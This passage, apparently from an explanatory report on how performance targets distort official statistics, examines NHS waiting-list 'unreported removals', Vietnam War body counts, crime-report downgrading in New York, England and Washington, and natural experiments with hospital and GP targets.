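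Even so, the study covers only the effect of the deadline itself, not of the changes hospitals had made to staffing and computer systems since the target came in. Most hospitals were meeting the target or coming close in those years, so the result may not hold when they miss it by a wide margin. But it shows why a spike alone is not evidence of harm. A spike proves that people are responding to the target, and finding out whether the response hurts anyone takes separate evidence about the goal.

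### Whether the waiting list adds up

Some figures have to agree with each other. If a hospital starts the month with 100 patients waiting, adds 20 and treats 15, it should end with 105. If it reports 100, five patients have left the list without being counted as treated.

The same calculation can be done for the whole of England. The NHS counts referrals, which it calls pathways, so a patient waiting for two unrelated treatments counts as two cases. The opening figure below comes from NHS England's *NHS referral to treatment (RTT) waiting times data February 2026* (2026) and the rest from NHS England's *NHS referral to treatment (RTT) waiting times data March 2026* (2026). One large trust, in Sheffield, sent no data for either month, so the opening and closing figures both exclude it.

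| March 2026 | Cases |
|---|---|
| Waiting at the end of February | 7,124,952 |
| New cases, added | 1,925,831 |
| Completed cases, subtracted | 1,689,985 |
| List that these figures imply | 7,360,798 |
| List that hospitals reported | 7,014,879 |
| Difference | 345,919 |

NHS England calls this difference "unreported removals". In March it made up 17 percent of all the cases that left the list.

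Many unreported removals have an innocent explanation. NHS England's *Derived unreported removals* says that hospitals must send in their figures by the 13th working day of the next month and may count only cases completed in the month itself. If a clerk discovers in March that a patient had an operation in January, the hospital takes the case off the list but can't report it as a March completion. Hospitals also remove duplicates, referrals they could not accept and patients who missed their first appointment.

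Hospitals gave a usable reason for 113,000 of the unreported removals in 2025. The patient had started treatment in 49 percent of these cases, and in 50 percent of the cases that hospitals reported as completed. But the 113,000 cases were not a random sample, and they make up less than 4 percent of a year's unreported removals. NHS England also matched the removals to records of appointments and hospital stays, and found that at least 73 percent had involved some care, compared with at least 87 percent of reported completions.

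The comparison also shows that "completed" doesn't mean treated. A case can be completed when a doctor decides against treatment, or when the patient declines it or dies. According to a list of exchanges compiled by the opposition, a minister told the House of Commons in June 2026 that more than 85 percent of removals resulted from patient care and about 15 percent from checking the lists. Neither figure fits NHS England's own description, in which only about half of completed cases ended with the start of treatment and unreported removals have several causes besides list checks.

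### The dispute over unreported removals

In 2025 ministers said the health service was recovering, citing a fall of more than 260,000 in the waiting list since Labour took office. The trade journal HSJ then reported research that attributed the fall to unreported removals from the list, about 245,000 a month. Policy experts warned that the public had been given a "misleading" impression.

Whether unreported removals explain the fall in the list depends on whether they rose compared with some earlier period, and the answer varies with the period chosen. Their size alone is not enough evidence, because they already averaged 281,000 a month from late 2015 until the pandemic, before the list began to fall. Any large flow off the list will exceed a small net change in its length, so the same reasoning would attribute the whole fall to completed cases.

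According to NHS England, unreported removals made up 17 percent of all removals in the years before the pandemic and 14 percent since 2021. Ministers have cited the lower rate in their defense. The comparison is good evidence that unreported removals were not a new tactic, but the rate could still be higher than it was just before the list began to fall, even if it is lower than in 2019.

Sky News instead compared the figures with those under the previous government. Its analysis, in Vibe 107.6's *Nearly one fifth of improvement to hospital waiting list under Labour*, found that the list would have fallen by 110,000 rather than 330,000 if unreported removals had stayed at their earlier level. Extra removals therefore account for 220,000 cases, or two thirds of the fall. The analysis also attributed 17 percent of the improvement to unreported removals and 83 percent to more clinical activity,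 but those percentages refer to the list's change from growing to shrinking. That change is much larger than the fall, at about 1.3 million cases if 220,000 is 17 percent of it.

Payments to hospitals sharpened the dispute. The government wanted hospitals to check their lists for people who no longer needed treatment, a process called validation, and paid them £33 for each case closed above an agreed baseline. Andrew (2026), the Conservative opposition's health spokesman, wrote to the statistics regulator with a list of 26 attempts by members of parliament to learn what this had achieved. The government told them that the payments came to £32.5 million in the year to March 2026, enough for about 986,000 closures if all the money was paid at that rate, but that it did not hold a central count of cases removed through validation. Ministers therefore could not say how many removals they had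 paid for, or how many of those patients later had to rejoin the list.

Checking a waiting list is worthwhile, because a list full of people who have already had their operations is misleading. But paying hospitals for each case they close gives them a reason to close doubtful cases and no similar reason to find patients they have wrongly left out. National guidance requires a clinician to agree before a hospital returns a patient to the referring doctor, and requires letters to the patient and their family doctor. The government gave members of parliament no figures on how often hospitals followed this guidance.

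### The March 2026 target

The NHS had until March 2026 to meet its interim 18-week target of 65 percent. It reached 65.3 percent that month, up from 62.6 percent in February. NHS England's *“Huge moment” as the health service hits 18-week target* (2026) attributed the result to the service's best year on record, in which over half a million more people started treatment or completed their care than in the year before. HSJ's *Elective target hit after spike in ‘unreported removals’* quoted experts who said that a "record" spike in unreported removals had driven the "majority of the improvement" that month.

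The published figures support part of that criticism. In a written answer to parliament, *NHS: Waiting Lists*, the health minister Karin Smyth (2026) gave the year's totals as 18.6 million completed cases and 3.18 million unreported removals (about 265,000 a month). In March, completed cases were about a tenth above their monthly average, and unreported removals were almost a third above theirs. If unreported removals had stayed at their average, the list would have shrunk by about 29,000 instead of 110,000.

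The target was also met only narrowly. About 30,000 more cases of over 18 weeks, roughly a tenth of the month's unreported removals, would have taken the result below 65 percent. But the national totals don't show how long the removed patients had waited, so they can't prove that the removals decided the result.

A spike in the deadline month could also come from honest work. If hospitals rushed to check their lists in March, they would have found treatments from earlier months that they had failed to record. Removing those cases would make the list more accurate, but it wouldn't mean that anyone had been treated faster that month. Hospitals had also used extra funding to treat more people. Nuffield Trust's *Waiting list progress stalls after NHS ‘sprint’* (2026) puts that funding at over £100 million and notes that progress stalled in April and the list grew again.

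The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Review of compliance with the Code of Practice for Statistics* (2026), published in March, found that the figures still met official standards but that the public needed more information about the scale of unreported removals and the reasons for them. In July, the Office for Statistics Regulation (2026) replied to Andrew that the figures "only partially meet" the needs he had raised. The figures do not separate treated patients from those removed untreated, or show who later rejoined the list.

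By then, NHS England had begun publishing the number of unreported removals alongside the national totals. Its *Referral to Treatment (RTT) Waiting Times Statistics* set out plans for a nine-week effort in the summer and autumn of 2026 to improve hospitals' data, along with a study of why the removals happen.

Nobody could have done this sum before October 2015, because hospitals did not have to report new cases. The sum can also balance when something is wrong. If a hospital cancels a referral before sending in its monthly figures, the case never appears among the new cases or on the list, so leaving it out does not upset the balance.

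### Enemy dead and captured weapons

Other pairs of numbers are linked more loosely than the waiting-list figures, which have to add up exactly. A soldier usually carries a weapon, so an army that kills many soldiers and holds the ground afterwards should collect many weapons. If the reported dead far outnumber the weapons collected, either some of the dead were not armed soldiers or something kept the victors from finding their weapons.

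The best-known example is Operation Speedy Express, which the US Army's 9th Infantry Division carried out from December 1968 to May 1969 in the Mekong Delta, a crowded region south of Saigon. The division reported killing about 10,900 enemy soldiers and capturing 748 weapons, or about one weapon for every 15 dead.

The division explained that it had made many of its kills at night or from helicopters, when nobody could search the ground straight away. Weapons could sink in the canals and flooded fields, and surviving guerrillas could carry them off. The division also said that many guerrillas had no weapon. These explanations are plausible, especially in the delta.

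Kevin Buckley, a *Newsweek* correspondent, reported in his 1972 article *Pacification's Deadly Price* that American firepower had killed a great many civilians during the operation, perhaps as many as 5,000 according to one official. That year the Army's inspector general privately estimated that there might have been 5,000 to 7,000 civilian casualties. Units could count many of these deaths as enemy kills without breaking the rules, because MACV accepted any dead male of fighting age as a confirmed kill.

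Officers might also have invented some of the bodies, which would leave no weapons either. The ratio is the same whether a reported body was an invention, a farmer, or a guerrilla whose rifle sank in a canal. A false report misleads headquarters, but when a dead farmer is counted as an enemy, soldiers have killed someone they were supposed to protect and been rewarded for it under the metric.

Even if all 5,000 to 7,000 civilian casualties were deaths and the division counted every one as an enemy soldier, there would still be between 3,900 and 5,900 other dead, or five to eight for each captured weapon. Civilian deaths would therefore not account for the whole gap between reported deaths and captured weapons unless most guerrillas were unarmed or their weapons were lost.

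Separating the kills by how they happened would be a better test. If lost weapons were the main cause, the ratio should have been much lower in daytime infantry fights, where soldiers could search the ground, than in night air attacks. A ratio that stayed high in daylight would point to unarmed victims or invented bodies. The totals for the whole operation mix these fights together, so they are enough to justify investigating the body count but not to determine which explanation was right.

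## Checks against outside counts and original records

The number of captured weapons could raise doubts about the Army's body count but could not settle them. Settling such doubts requires a second source of information about the same events, such as an outside count or an audit of the original records. In an outside count, people who gain nothing from meeting the target measure the same thing.

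Crime figures can be checked against both outside counts and original records. A murder leads to a death certificate as well as a police report, and the owner of a stolen car often tells an insurer. Anyone with a second count can measure how far it differs from the police figures. New York's retired officers knew that colleagues had changed reports, but they couldn't say how much this had distorted the citywide figures.

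### New York's long fall in crime

According to the New York police, homicide fell by 82 percent between 1990 and 2009 and car theft by 94 percent. The department collected these figures and also got the credit for the declines, so the criminologist Franklin Zimring looked for counts from outside it. He found them for two of the seven major crimes (*The City that Became Safe*, 2011).

Health departments keep their own records of every death. Over those 19 years, their annual homicide figures had a correlation of .999 with the police figures, where 1 would mean that the two always moved in step. The correlation would have been just as high if the police had left out the same share of murders every year, such as one in ten. But that wouldn't have changed the percentage fall, which was what people doubted.

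For car theft, Zimring obtained claims data from two insurance industry bureaus. The more complete set showed a fall of just over 90 percent between 1990 and 2009, compared with 94 percent in the police figures. For every 100 thefts recorded in 1990, insurers therefore still recorded almost 10 in 2009, while the police recorded 6. If both sources had counted the same thefts in 1990, the police would have been missing more than a third of them by 2009. But the gap may have arisen because insurers hear only from owners who have theft cover. Both sources show that car theft fell by about nine tenths.

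Nobody outside the police counts robberies, so Zimring compared the police count with killings committed during robberies, which are much harder to hide. If precincts had concealed robberies, recorded robberies would have fallen faster than these killings. Other robberies fell 84 percent, and the killings fell by more. In Scientific American's *How New York City Beat Crime*, Zimring adds that a citywide police office, not the precincts, reports the killings. Surveys that ask residents whether they have been victims of crime also confirmed the falls in robbery and burglary.

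City Journal (2014) looked instead at what happened after Ray Kelly, the commissioner whom critics accused of demanding impossible reductions, left at the end of 2013. If the earlier fall had been false and the misreporting had then stopped, recorded crime should have jumped, but felonies fell another 4 percent in 2014. This is weaker evidence than Zimring's because, as City Journal acknowledged, the misreporting might have continued under the new commissioner.

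Zimring's checks work best for crimes that are hard to hide. Precincts can more easily misclassify grand larceny and felony assault. An assault, for example, is a felony only if the injury is serious enough. Neither grand larceny nor felony assault had an outside count like those for homicide and car theft.

### The 2013 review of New York's crime reports

An audit can include those crimes. Early in 2011, after the first survey of retired captains and the release of Schoolcraft's recordings, Kelly asked three former federal prosecutors to review how the department checked its figures. Robert Morvillo died during the review. The report by the other two, David Kelley and Sharon McCarthy, is dated April 2013, and the department released it in July.

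The department's auditors already reread samples of crime reports and calculated the error rate for each category. But the department's annual totals took no account of errors among lesser offenses, as Morganteen (2013) reports. If an officer records a robbery as a petty theft, an auditor who checks only recorded robberies will not see it.

The committee used the error rates for lesser offenses to estimate how many serious crimes were missing from the official count. For example, if auditors found that 2 in every 100 lost-property reports really described a grand larceny, a city with 50,000 lost-property reports would be missing about 1,000 grand larcenies. For 2009, the committee estimated that more than 2,000 grand larcenies and 619 felony assaults were missing. The police reported just over 16,000 felony assaults that year. The committee's estimate of missing felony assaults for 2010 was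 782.

DNAinfo's *NYPD Audit Finds Thousands of Crimes Were Downgraded* (2013) gives the effect on the trend.

| Change from 2009 to 2010 | As reported | After the committee's correction |
|---|---|---|
| Robbery | +4.8% | +5.4% |
| Felony assault | +1.1% | +2.0% |
| Burglary | −4.3% | −4.0% |
| Grand larceny | −3.6% | −2.9% |

The correction made the year look worse in all four categories. It changed the trend for felony assault because more assaults were missing in 2010 than in 2009. If the same share had been missing in both years, the totals would have been too low but the percentage change would have been right.

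The committee praised the department's audits as "robust" but found that they were designed mainly to catch honest mistakes. It found "few other procedures in place" to guard against an officer who wanted to manipulate a report, according to *NYPD Downgrades Crimes Despite Its Best Efforts, Report Finds* (2013). The department had promised to retrain officers who made "egregious" errors, but it had no way of tracking whether it did. Some errors may also have overstated crime. *Here's why the NYPD changes your stolen property to lost property* mentions an officer who told the committee he might inflate crime late in the year, so that his superiors would not expect even lower figures from him later.

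Error rates don't explain why an officer chose the wrong category, so the committee also asked about pressure. Every officer and commander it interviewed denied feeling pressure from superiors to manipulate reports. John Eterno, one of the researchers behind the surveys, objected that the interviewees came from only four precincts, which the department had picked. The committee also had no power to compel evidence. The interviewees still worked for the department and had good reason to be cautious, so their denials don't outweigh the anonymous surveys. The estimates of missing crimes are more reliable because they come from rereading reports, although the department's own staff reread them.

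### A real fall whose size was overstated

Zimring's findings and the committee's are compatible because the errors in the police counts were small compared with the fall in crime. Crime across the United States fell by about 40 percent during the 1990s. If New York's crime had fallen by only that much by 2009, while its police reported a fall of 80 percent, there would have been 60 serious crimes in 2009 for every 100 in 1990. The police would have reported 20 of those 60, leaving out two of every three. The committee estimated that they left out fewer than one in 25 felony assaults that year.

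Errors could also have built up over time. The correction for felony assault, the largest in the table, raised the 2010 count by about 0.9 percent relative to 2009. If undercounting had grown by that much every year for 19 years, the true number of crimes at the end would have been about 18 percent higher than the reported number, and a reported fall of 80 percent would have been a real fall of about 76 percent.

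The same errors matter far more over a single year. In 2010, felony assault rose almost twice as fast as the police reported. Police managers use CompStat to hold commanders to account for changes over weeks and months in a single precinct, where a few misclassified reports can make a rise in crime look like a fall. New York's figures could therefore be a poor basis for judging a commander's performance over a year, even if they were good enough to describe two decades of falling crime.

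### Unrecorded crime in England and Wales

The New York committee worked from written crime reports, so it could not count crimes that officers had never written up. In 2014 the police inspectorate for England and Wales, then called HMIC, started instead with samples of calls and other reports from the public in all 43 police forces. Its inspectors decided which of these reports described a crime and then checked whether the force had recorded it.

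Replying to a parliamentary committee that year, the UK Government acknowledged that the first 13 inspections had revealed "some significant failings". The final report, HMIC's *Crime-recording* (2014), estimated that the police had failed to record 19 percent of reported crimes, or more than 800,000 a year. They had not recorded about a quarter of reported sexual offenses and a third of reported violent offenses.

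An audit that starts later in the process can find far fewer errors. Also in 2014, the Chicago Office of Inspector General compared officers' written accounts of assault-related incidents with the categories assigned to them, and found that 3.1 percent of the incidents were misclassified. It did not check whether the accounts were accurate. This method could not have found an assault that an officer had not recorded, though Chicago's police may also have been more careful than England's.

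The 19 percent figure also doesn't show the trend by itself. If the police had missed 19 percent of crimes every year, the fall they reported would have been right. The evidence on the trend came from the national crime survey, which covers crimes people have suffered and whether they told the police. In 2013 government statisticians compared the survey with police figures for similar crimes and found that the police figures had fallen faster from about 2006. This suggested that forces were recording a shrinking share of the crimes victims reported to them.

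In January 2014 the UK Statistics Authority, which oversees official figures, withdrew the "National Statistics" quality mark from the police figures but not from the survey. Inspectors estimated that forces recorded 80.5 percent of reported crimes in 2014 and about 92 percent in 2021–22, but the police figures had still not regained the mark by 2024.

Raising the recording rate from 80.5 to 92 percent adds about 15 percent to recorded crime even if no more crimes take place. A force that becomes more honest therefore appears to be doing worse, and anyone who compares its figures from before and after the repair needs the survey to tell better recording from more crime.

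### Altered reports in Washington

The Washington police commanders who testified to Congress in 2025 disagreed about whether anyone had pressed them to reclassify crimes. The department's internal investigators examined the crime reports directly and finished a 554-page account in the spring of 2026. The department has not published the account, but the Washington Times (2026) describes its contents.

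One captain had downgraded 360 theft reports to "taking property without right", an offense that does not appear in the public daily report. He admitted to investigators that he had classified crimes improperly, and blamed pressure and mistreatment from senior officers at crime briefings. The Second District used "taking property without right" disproportionately often, followed closely by the Fifth. A former commander of the Third District had reclassified 157 offenses but said he did so to make the records more accurate. A lieutenant told investigators that "everyone knew" the Seventh District was "cooking the books".

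The investigation linked 19 officers to misconduct, and 13 of them faced dismissal. It did not find that Pamela Smith, the former chief, had ordered anyone to misclassify a crime. Federal prosecutors had separately found that the police misclassified a significant number of reports, but they brought no charges. By late July two of the 13 had left the department and the other 11 were on leave, according to Newsday (2026).

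The 360 thefts are better evidence than the surveys could provide, because an investigator can reread each report and say how it should have been classified. But to find out how wrong the citywide total was, someone would have to reread a random sample of reports from every district, as the New York auditors did, instead of concentrating on officers already under suspicion.

The city's inspector general did not do this either. Mayor Muriel Bowser had asked for an examination of the allegations, but the inspector general chose not to duplicate the other investigations and reviewed the department's safeguards instead. *The Metropolitan Police Department's Crime Data Reporting Processes and Data Reliability Controls* (D.C. Office of the Inspector General, 2026), published on July 28, describes a "prolonged, systemic breakdown" between 2015 and 2025.

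Until about 2013 the department had a Staff Review Unit, whose examiners checked that the category of each crime matched the officer's written account. They worked outside the patrol command and could send reports back for correction. The department closed the unit while changing computer systems and never replaced it. District commanders and their staff, who were judged by the resulting crime figures, then took over the checking.

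In the newer computer system, a user with the right permissions could change the category of an approved report without a second approval, and the system did not notify the officer who had written it. The system kept a log of edits, but no unit routinely read it. The department's risk managers had never checked the accuracy of crime reports, even after outside investigations began.

These findings explain how hundreds of altered reports could go unnoticed, but weak safeguards don't prove that the totals were wrong. NOTUS's *Inspection Finds ‘Systemic Breakdown’ in D.C Police’s Crime Reporting* points out that homicides, which are very hard to conceal, have fallen every year since 2023. Police officers and close observers generally accept that the city has become much safer. The improvement is harder to measure for thefts and assaults, where the known alterations took place.

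The department accepted all five of the inspector general's recommendations. It planned to have a new unit checking reports by late August 2026 and fully operational by the new year.

### New York's figures in 2026

New York never stopped auditing its crime figures, and the audits have raised a new question about the accuracy of the totals it announces first. The police department publishes each month's total within days and corrects it for months afterwards. Vital City (2026), a journal about New York's government, compared first and later figures for 95 months between 2018 and November 2025. The major crime total rose after every first announcement, by an average of 2.7 percent.

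Murder totals rose by an average of 13.5 percent after the first count, and felony assault totals rose by 4.4 percent. Vital City attributes the revisions to reclassification, not fraud. Someone shot in March might die in May, which turns a felony assault into a murder, and hospital records might show that an injury was worse than it looked. Car theft totals fell by about 1 percent, partly because some owners discovered that the city had towed their cars.

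The corrections distort the announced trend because the department compares a new month's uncorrected count with the corrected count for the same month a year earlier. Suppose 1,000 crimes occur in both months and corrections always raise the first count by 4.5 percent. The department will first report about 957 crimes for the new month and announce a fall of more than 4 percent.

Lane (2026) found in *Crime is mostly down in NYC* that New York City's police department added more than 900 crimes to its first count for the second quarter of 2025, which reduced the announced fall in crime from 3.4 percent to 0.5 percent. Officials had also celebrated a fall in subway crime for the first half of that year, but the corrected figures showed a rise of about 1.5 percent.

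The corrections have also grown. They averaged 4.5 percent for the 2025 months that Vital City examined, and 11.2 percent for subway crime. More officers may be getting the category wrong at first, perhaps because of pressure or because those newly assigned to the subway lack experience. Auditors may also be looking harder and catching errors they used to miss. Vital City could not distinguish between these explanations, which have opposite implications for how much to trust the final figures. An outside team could tell whether the initial error rate was rising by rereading a random sample of first reports each year under the same rules.

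In March 2025 the department removed a captain from a subway district in Queens after an internal audit. He had allegedly told subordinates to forge signatures and reclassify valid complaints. The department confirmed that a "handful" of reports had been intentionally misclassified but said they had little effect on the district's totals.

The department told Lane that hundreds of officials from separate units review some 300,000 complaints a year, and that even by the corrected figures, 2025 was the safest year on the subway since 2009, apart from the pandemic. Eterno praised the current commissioner's oversight but argued that the police should have an outside auditor, as publicly traded companies do. The City Council held a hearing about the data on September 16, 2026 (Tissera, *NYC Council probes NYPD stats*, 2026). Before the hearing, the department pointed to its "multiple layers of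 internal auditing" (ABC7 New York, *NYC Council to question NYPD on how crime data is collected*, 2026).

In October the NYPD (2026) announced that major crime had fallen by nearly 7 percent in the first nine months of the year. Vital City advises readers to add 4 or 5 percentage points to any change announced for a single month. Applying that adjustment to the nine-month figure would leave a fall of 2 or 3 percent. The true fall is probably somewhat larger, though still smaller than announced, because the department had already corrected some of the earlier months.

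### Missing reports and mismatched counts

An audit of crime reports misses victims whom the police turned away. The English inspectors could find some of these cases because calls to the police leave a record, but they could not find people who had given up calling. A survey of victims can include those people, though it depends on their memory and willingness to answer.

Washington's inspector general wanted the police to compare emergency calls with crime reports regularly. In one case from August 2025, a police supervisor who believed three calls were about one event told a dispatcher to log them under a single number. The dispatcher questioned the instruction, and the calls turned out to be about three separate burglaries. If the dispatcher had obeyed, an auditor reading the resulting report would have had no reason to look for the other two burglaries.

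The department rejected this part of the recommendation, arguing that call operators are not trained in criminal law and that an officer at the scene will often reach a different conclusion from an operator on the phone. The inspector general replied that such differences were not errors in themselves, and that the purpose was to find calls that should have led to a report but didn't. The department's objection is a good reason not to treat every mismatch as misconduct, but it doesn't justify refusing to review a sample of them.

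Outside counts can also differ from police counts for innocent reasons. Washington's police listed 126 homicides in 2025 and the FBI's national system listed 116 for the city, but the inspector general considers both correct. The police count incidents by the date of the report, while the FBI counts victims by the date of the crime and includes cases from other agencies. The two also classify some crimes differently, so an attack with pepper spray may be a simple assault in the city's figures and an aggravated assault in the FBI's.

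A gap between two counts in a single year is therefore weak evidence of manipulation, but a gap that widens while the definitions stay the same is much stronger evidence. The English survey showed such a widening gap a year before the inspectors read the call records.

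## Comparisons of places and periods with and without a target

An audit or an outside count can show that a reported number is wrong, but not whether the organization would have done better without a target. A hospital with a waiting-time target might hide some long waits and still treat people sooner than it would have without one.

To weigh these effects, researchers need to know what would have happened without the target. They can sometimes find out from a natural experiment, in which a policy applies to one group of people but not to a similar group. Researchers could make this comparison for England's targets for hospital admissions, because Scotland chose not to adopt them, but not for the four-hour A&E target.

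### England and Scotland

In 1999 the British government gave Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland control of their own health services. The next year England announced a limit on how long patients could wait for a hospital bed after a specialist had decided to admit them. The limit was 18 months by March 2001 and fell in steps to six months in December 2005. English managers faced published results and the threat of dismissal. Scotland kept an older limit of 12 months without either.

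*Did 'targets and terror' Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2007) found that the English policy reduced the share of patients on the list who had waited longer than the targets allowed. Hospitals could have achieved that just by taking people off the list. A second study, *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2008), used the records of patients who were eventually admitted, which give the dates of the decision to admit and of the admission. A hospital could not change either date by suspending the patient from the list.

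The researchers compared the two years before April 1999 with the four years after April 2000, leaving out the year of transition:

effect = (England after − England before) − (Scotland after − Scotland before)

Subtracting Scotland's change removes anything that affected both countries equally, such as a new surgical technique. The estimates imply that the average wait fell by four or five days in England and rose by about eight in Scotland, so the estimated effect of the policy is a reduction of 13 days. At the 90th percentile, the wait that only one patient in ten exceeded, the reduction was 55 days. The shortest waits in England became about a day longer than if they had changed as Scotland's did.

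About two thirds of the 13 days therefore came from longer waits in Scotland. The estimate is right only if English waits would have lengthened in the same way without the targets.

### Wales and the other differences between the nations

Some evidence supports that assumption. Average waits followed similar trends in England and Scotland before 1999, and Propper and colleagues note that waits also lengthened in Wales and Northern Ireland, which did not adopt England's policy either. They chose Scotland for the main comparison because fewer patients cross the border for treatment between England and Scotland than between England and Wales.

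*Naming & Shaming* (Besley, Bevan and Burchardi, 2009) compared England with Wales. Both countries had targets for hospital admissions, but from 2001 they treated hospitals that missed them differently. According to Propper and colleagues, the paper also found that the English policy shortened waits. This suggests that the way England enforced its targets mattered.

But the nations differed in more than their targets. Scotland reorganized its hospitals around networks of clinicians, and *Do Financial Incentives trump Clinical Guidance?* (Papanicolas and McGuire, 2015) describes major differences in how the two countries came to pay hospitals. England's targets also came with extra money. When Propper and colleagues adjusted for spending, staffing and the population's need for care, the estimated effect grew slightly, to 16 days. They could not adjust for everything, though. For example, the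 average English wait started 26 days longer than Scotland's, so England may have had more room to improve.

A comparison within England avoids these problems, because every hospital worked under the same national policies. Propper and colleagues measured the pressure on each hospital by the share of its waiting patients who would pass the limit by the end of the quarter unless treated. For each extra percentage point, a typical hospital admitted about 40 more patients that quarter, an increase of 1 percent. This is good evidence that hospitals responded to the targets themselves, although it can't separate the effect of the number from that of the threat to managers' jobs.

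### The search for harm to other patients

Propper and colleagues looked for signs that English hospitals had cut waits by neglecting other work. They found no sign that hospitals treated fewer emergency patients or sent people home sooner, and non-emergency admissions rose by 11 percent relative to Scotland. The share of urgent patients admitted within two weeks fell by about two percentage points relative to Scotland, but the two countries had begun to diverge before the targets, so the researchers could not tell whether the targets caused the fall.

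Deaths within 30 days of admission fell by 0.33 percentage points relative to Scotland, from a typical rate of 1.7 percent. Among heart attack patients they fell by 2.1 points, from a typical 15.8 percent. These figures are evidence against serious harm, but only weak evidence that the targets saved lives. People having a heart attack do not join a waiting list, so something else was probably improving in English hospitals. Within England, hospitals under more pressure from the targets did not have significantly more or fewer deaths.

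The researchers did find that hospitals manipulated their lists. A hospital could suspend patients who were unfit for surgery or unable to attend, and their time suspended did not count toward the target. It could also remove patients from the list. For each extra percentage point of pressure, a typical hospital suspended about 8 more patients in the quarter and removed about 14 more.

Propper and colleagues concluded that the suspensions and removals either reflected better management of the lists or were too rare to affect patients' health overall. They could be wrong about the patients who left the list, because they measured health only among patients the hospitals treated, and someone removed from the list might never have had the operation. Even so, the pressure that led a hospital to take about 22 patients off its list, some temporarily, also led it to admit about 40 more. A minister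 who knew only about the suspensions and removals might have scrapped a target that was getting more people treated.

### Ending payments to family doctors

Researchers can also see what effect a target had when it is removed. Since 2004 the Quality and Outcomes Framework has paid British family doctors' practices according to the share of their patients who receive certain kinds of care or reach certain results. Each of these measures is called an indicator. The scheme originally provided 20 to 25 percent of a practice's income.

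Practices gamed some of the indicators. Ho, Mercer and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of UK Quality and Outcomes Framework pay-for-performance programme*, describe evidence that blood pressure readings that counted toward payment were lower than those taken at other times of the year and tended to fall right at the target.

In February 2014, when the government was about to stop paying for a large group of indicators, Guthrie and Morales (2014) wrote in *What happens when pay for performance stops?* that there was no evidence of serious harm from removals so far, but that future ones needed evaluation. The evidence at the time included a study in which performance on eight indicators stayed stable after payment ended. That study offered only limited reassurance, because practices still had an indirect reason to do most of the work those indicators measured. For example, a practice paid for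 controlling its patients' blood pressure still has to measure it.

Minchin, Roland and colleagues (2018), in *Quality of Care in the United Kingdom after Removal of Financial Incentives*, studied 12 indicators for which payment ended in 2014. They used records from 2010 to 2017 at 2,819 English practices with more than 20 million patients. In the first year after payment ended, recorded performance fell on all 12 indicators but changed little on six others for which payment continued.

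The largest drop, 62.3 percentage points, was in the share of patients with high blood pressure whose records showed they had received lifestyle advice. Doctors have to record this advice separately to get credit for it, so without the payment some may have kept giving it but stopped recording it. Laboratory results enter the record automatically, yet thyroid tests for patients with an underactive thyroid fell by 12.1 points, and the share of heart patients recorded as having their cholesterol under control fell by 10.7 points. Minchin and colleagues concluded that part of the overall decline was probably in record-keeping, but that the laboratory figures suggested doctors had also changed the care they gave.

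The cholesterol figure could fall without patients becoming less healthy. The indicator counted people whose latest test in the past 12 months was below a limit, so someone who had not been tested counted the same as someone with high cholesterol. If doctors stopped testing patients whose cholesterol had been normal for years, the figure would fall.

### Scotland ends its scheme

The 12 indicators were not chosen at random, since officials tend to retire an indicator because performance is already high or because they think it matters less than others. Scotland provided a broader test in April 2016, when it ended the payments altogether to reduce doctors' paperwork but kept collecting data for three years. England, which kept the payments, now served as the comparison.

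*Estimated impact from the withdrawal of primary care financial incentives* (Morales, Minchin and colleagues, 2023) compared 16 indicators in Scotland and England. One year after Scotland withdrew the incentives, 12 of its indicators were below the level predicted from earlier trends and England's results. After three years, 10 were. The drops were largest for indicators that depended most on staff making an entry.

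| Indicator in Scotland | How it enters the record | Change relative to England after three years |
|---|---|---|
| Care plan for serious mental illness | Staff tick a box | −40.2 points |
| Foot check for diabetes | Staff tick a box | −22.8 points |
| Controlled blood pressure in people with hypertension | Staff enter a reading | −13.7 points |
| Blood sugar below the loosest of three limits | Laboratory result, automatic | −5.0 points |
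| Aspirin or a similar drug for heart disease | Prescription, almost always electronic | −1.4 points (could be chance) |

Staff could also type a blood pressure reading into their general notes, where another doctor would see it but the indicator would not count it. For these reasons, Morales and colleagues relied most on the prescriptions and laboratory results, and concluded that ending the payments probably had small negative effects on actual care.

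The larger drops are harder to interpret. The share of patients with a recorded mental health care plan fell from 65 percent in 2013–14 to 24 percent in 2018–19. Writing these plans takes time, so practices may in fact have written far fewer of them. But practices had been paid without having to show that their plans were any good, so some of the earlier plans may have had little substance.

### What later studies add

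Ho and colleagues combined the results of studies of the scheme published up to September 2024. One year after payment began, the typical indicator was 6.1 percentage points above its earlier trend, but after three years it was only 0.7 points above. One year after payment ended, the typical indicator was 10.7 points below its trend, and after three years it was 12.8 points below.

These figures cover different sets of indicators, so they are not evidence that ending payment did many times more harm than starting it had done good. For 14 groups of indicators with data on both changes, the typical gain after three years was 1.4 points and the typical loss was 3.9. Care had also been improving before 2004 for other reasons, and Ho and colleagues had to assume that it would have kept improving at the same rate without the payments. If improvement would have slowed, the payments did more good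 than estimated. The payments may also have weakened doctors' own motivation, leaving less of it when the money stopped.

What replaces the payments may matter too. Health officials in Tower Hamlets, east London, let practices leave the scheme without losing money and join a local one that encouraged more rounded care. *Opting out of the Quality and Outcomes Framework* (Tzortziou Brown, Hayre and Ford, 2024) found that scores fell only slightly at the 29 practices that left, compared with the seven that stayed. But the practices chose whether to leave, so those that left may have been the most confident of keeping up standards. Morales and colleagues also point to three studies in which care held up after payments ended. All three had combined payments with other help, such as training.

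### The indicators retired in 2025

England permanently retired another 32 indicators in April 2025. No evaluation of their removal seems to have been published yet. Primary Care IT's *Annex B*, a guide from a company that supports practices' software, classes 19 of the 32 as disease registers (lists of patients with a given condition).

The national statistics still include these patients. NHS England's *Quality and Outcomes Framework, 2025-26* (2026) reports that the largest change in any condition's recorded prevalence was a rise of 0.7 percentage points, so no common condition dropped out of the records on a large scale. But a condition that affects one patient in a hundred could have lost half its register with a change of only 0.5 points. Practices also still need the registers because many of the remaining indicators tie payment to treating a given share of the patients listed.

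Any evaluation of the change will also need a carefully chosen starting point. A minister's answer to parliament, in Parallel Parliament's *General Practitioners* (2025), states that the 32 indicators were already "income-protected" in 2024–25, so practices' income from them did not depend on that year's results. NHS England's *Frequently asked questions* warns that figures for protected indicators may not reflect what practices did that year. Researchers who treat 2024–25 as the last year of normal payment could miss a decline that had already begun.

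### Keeping the data after removing the metric

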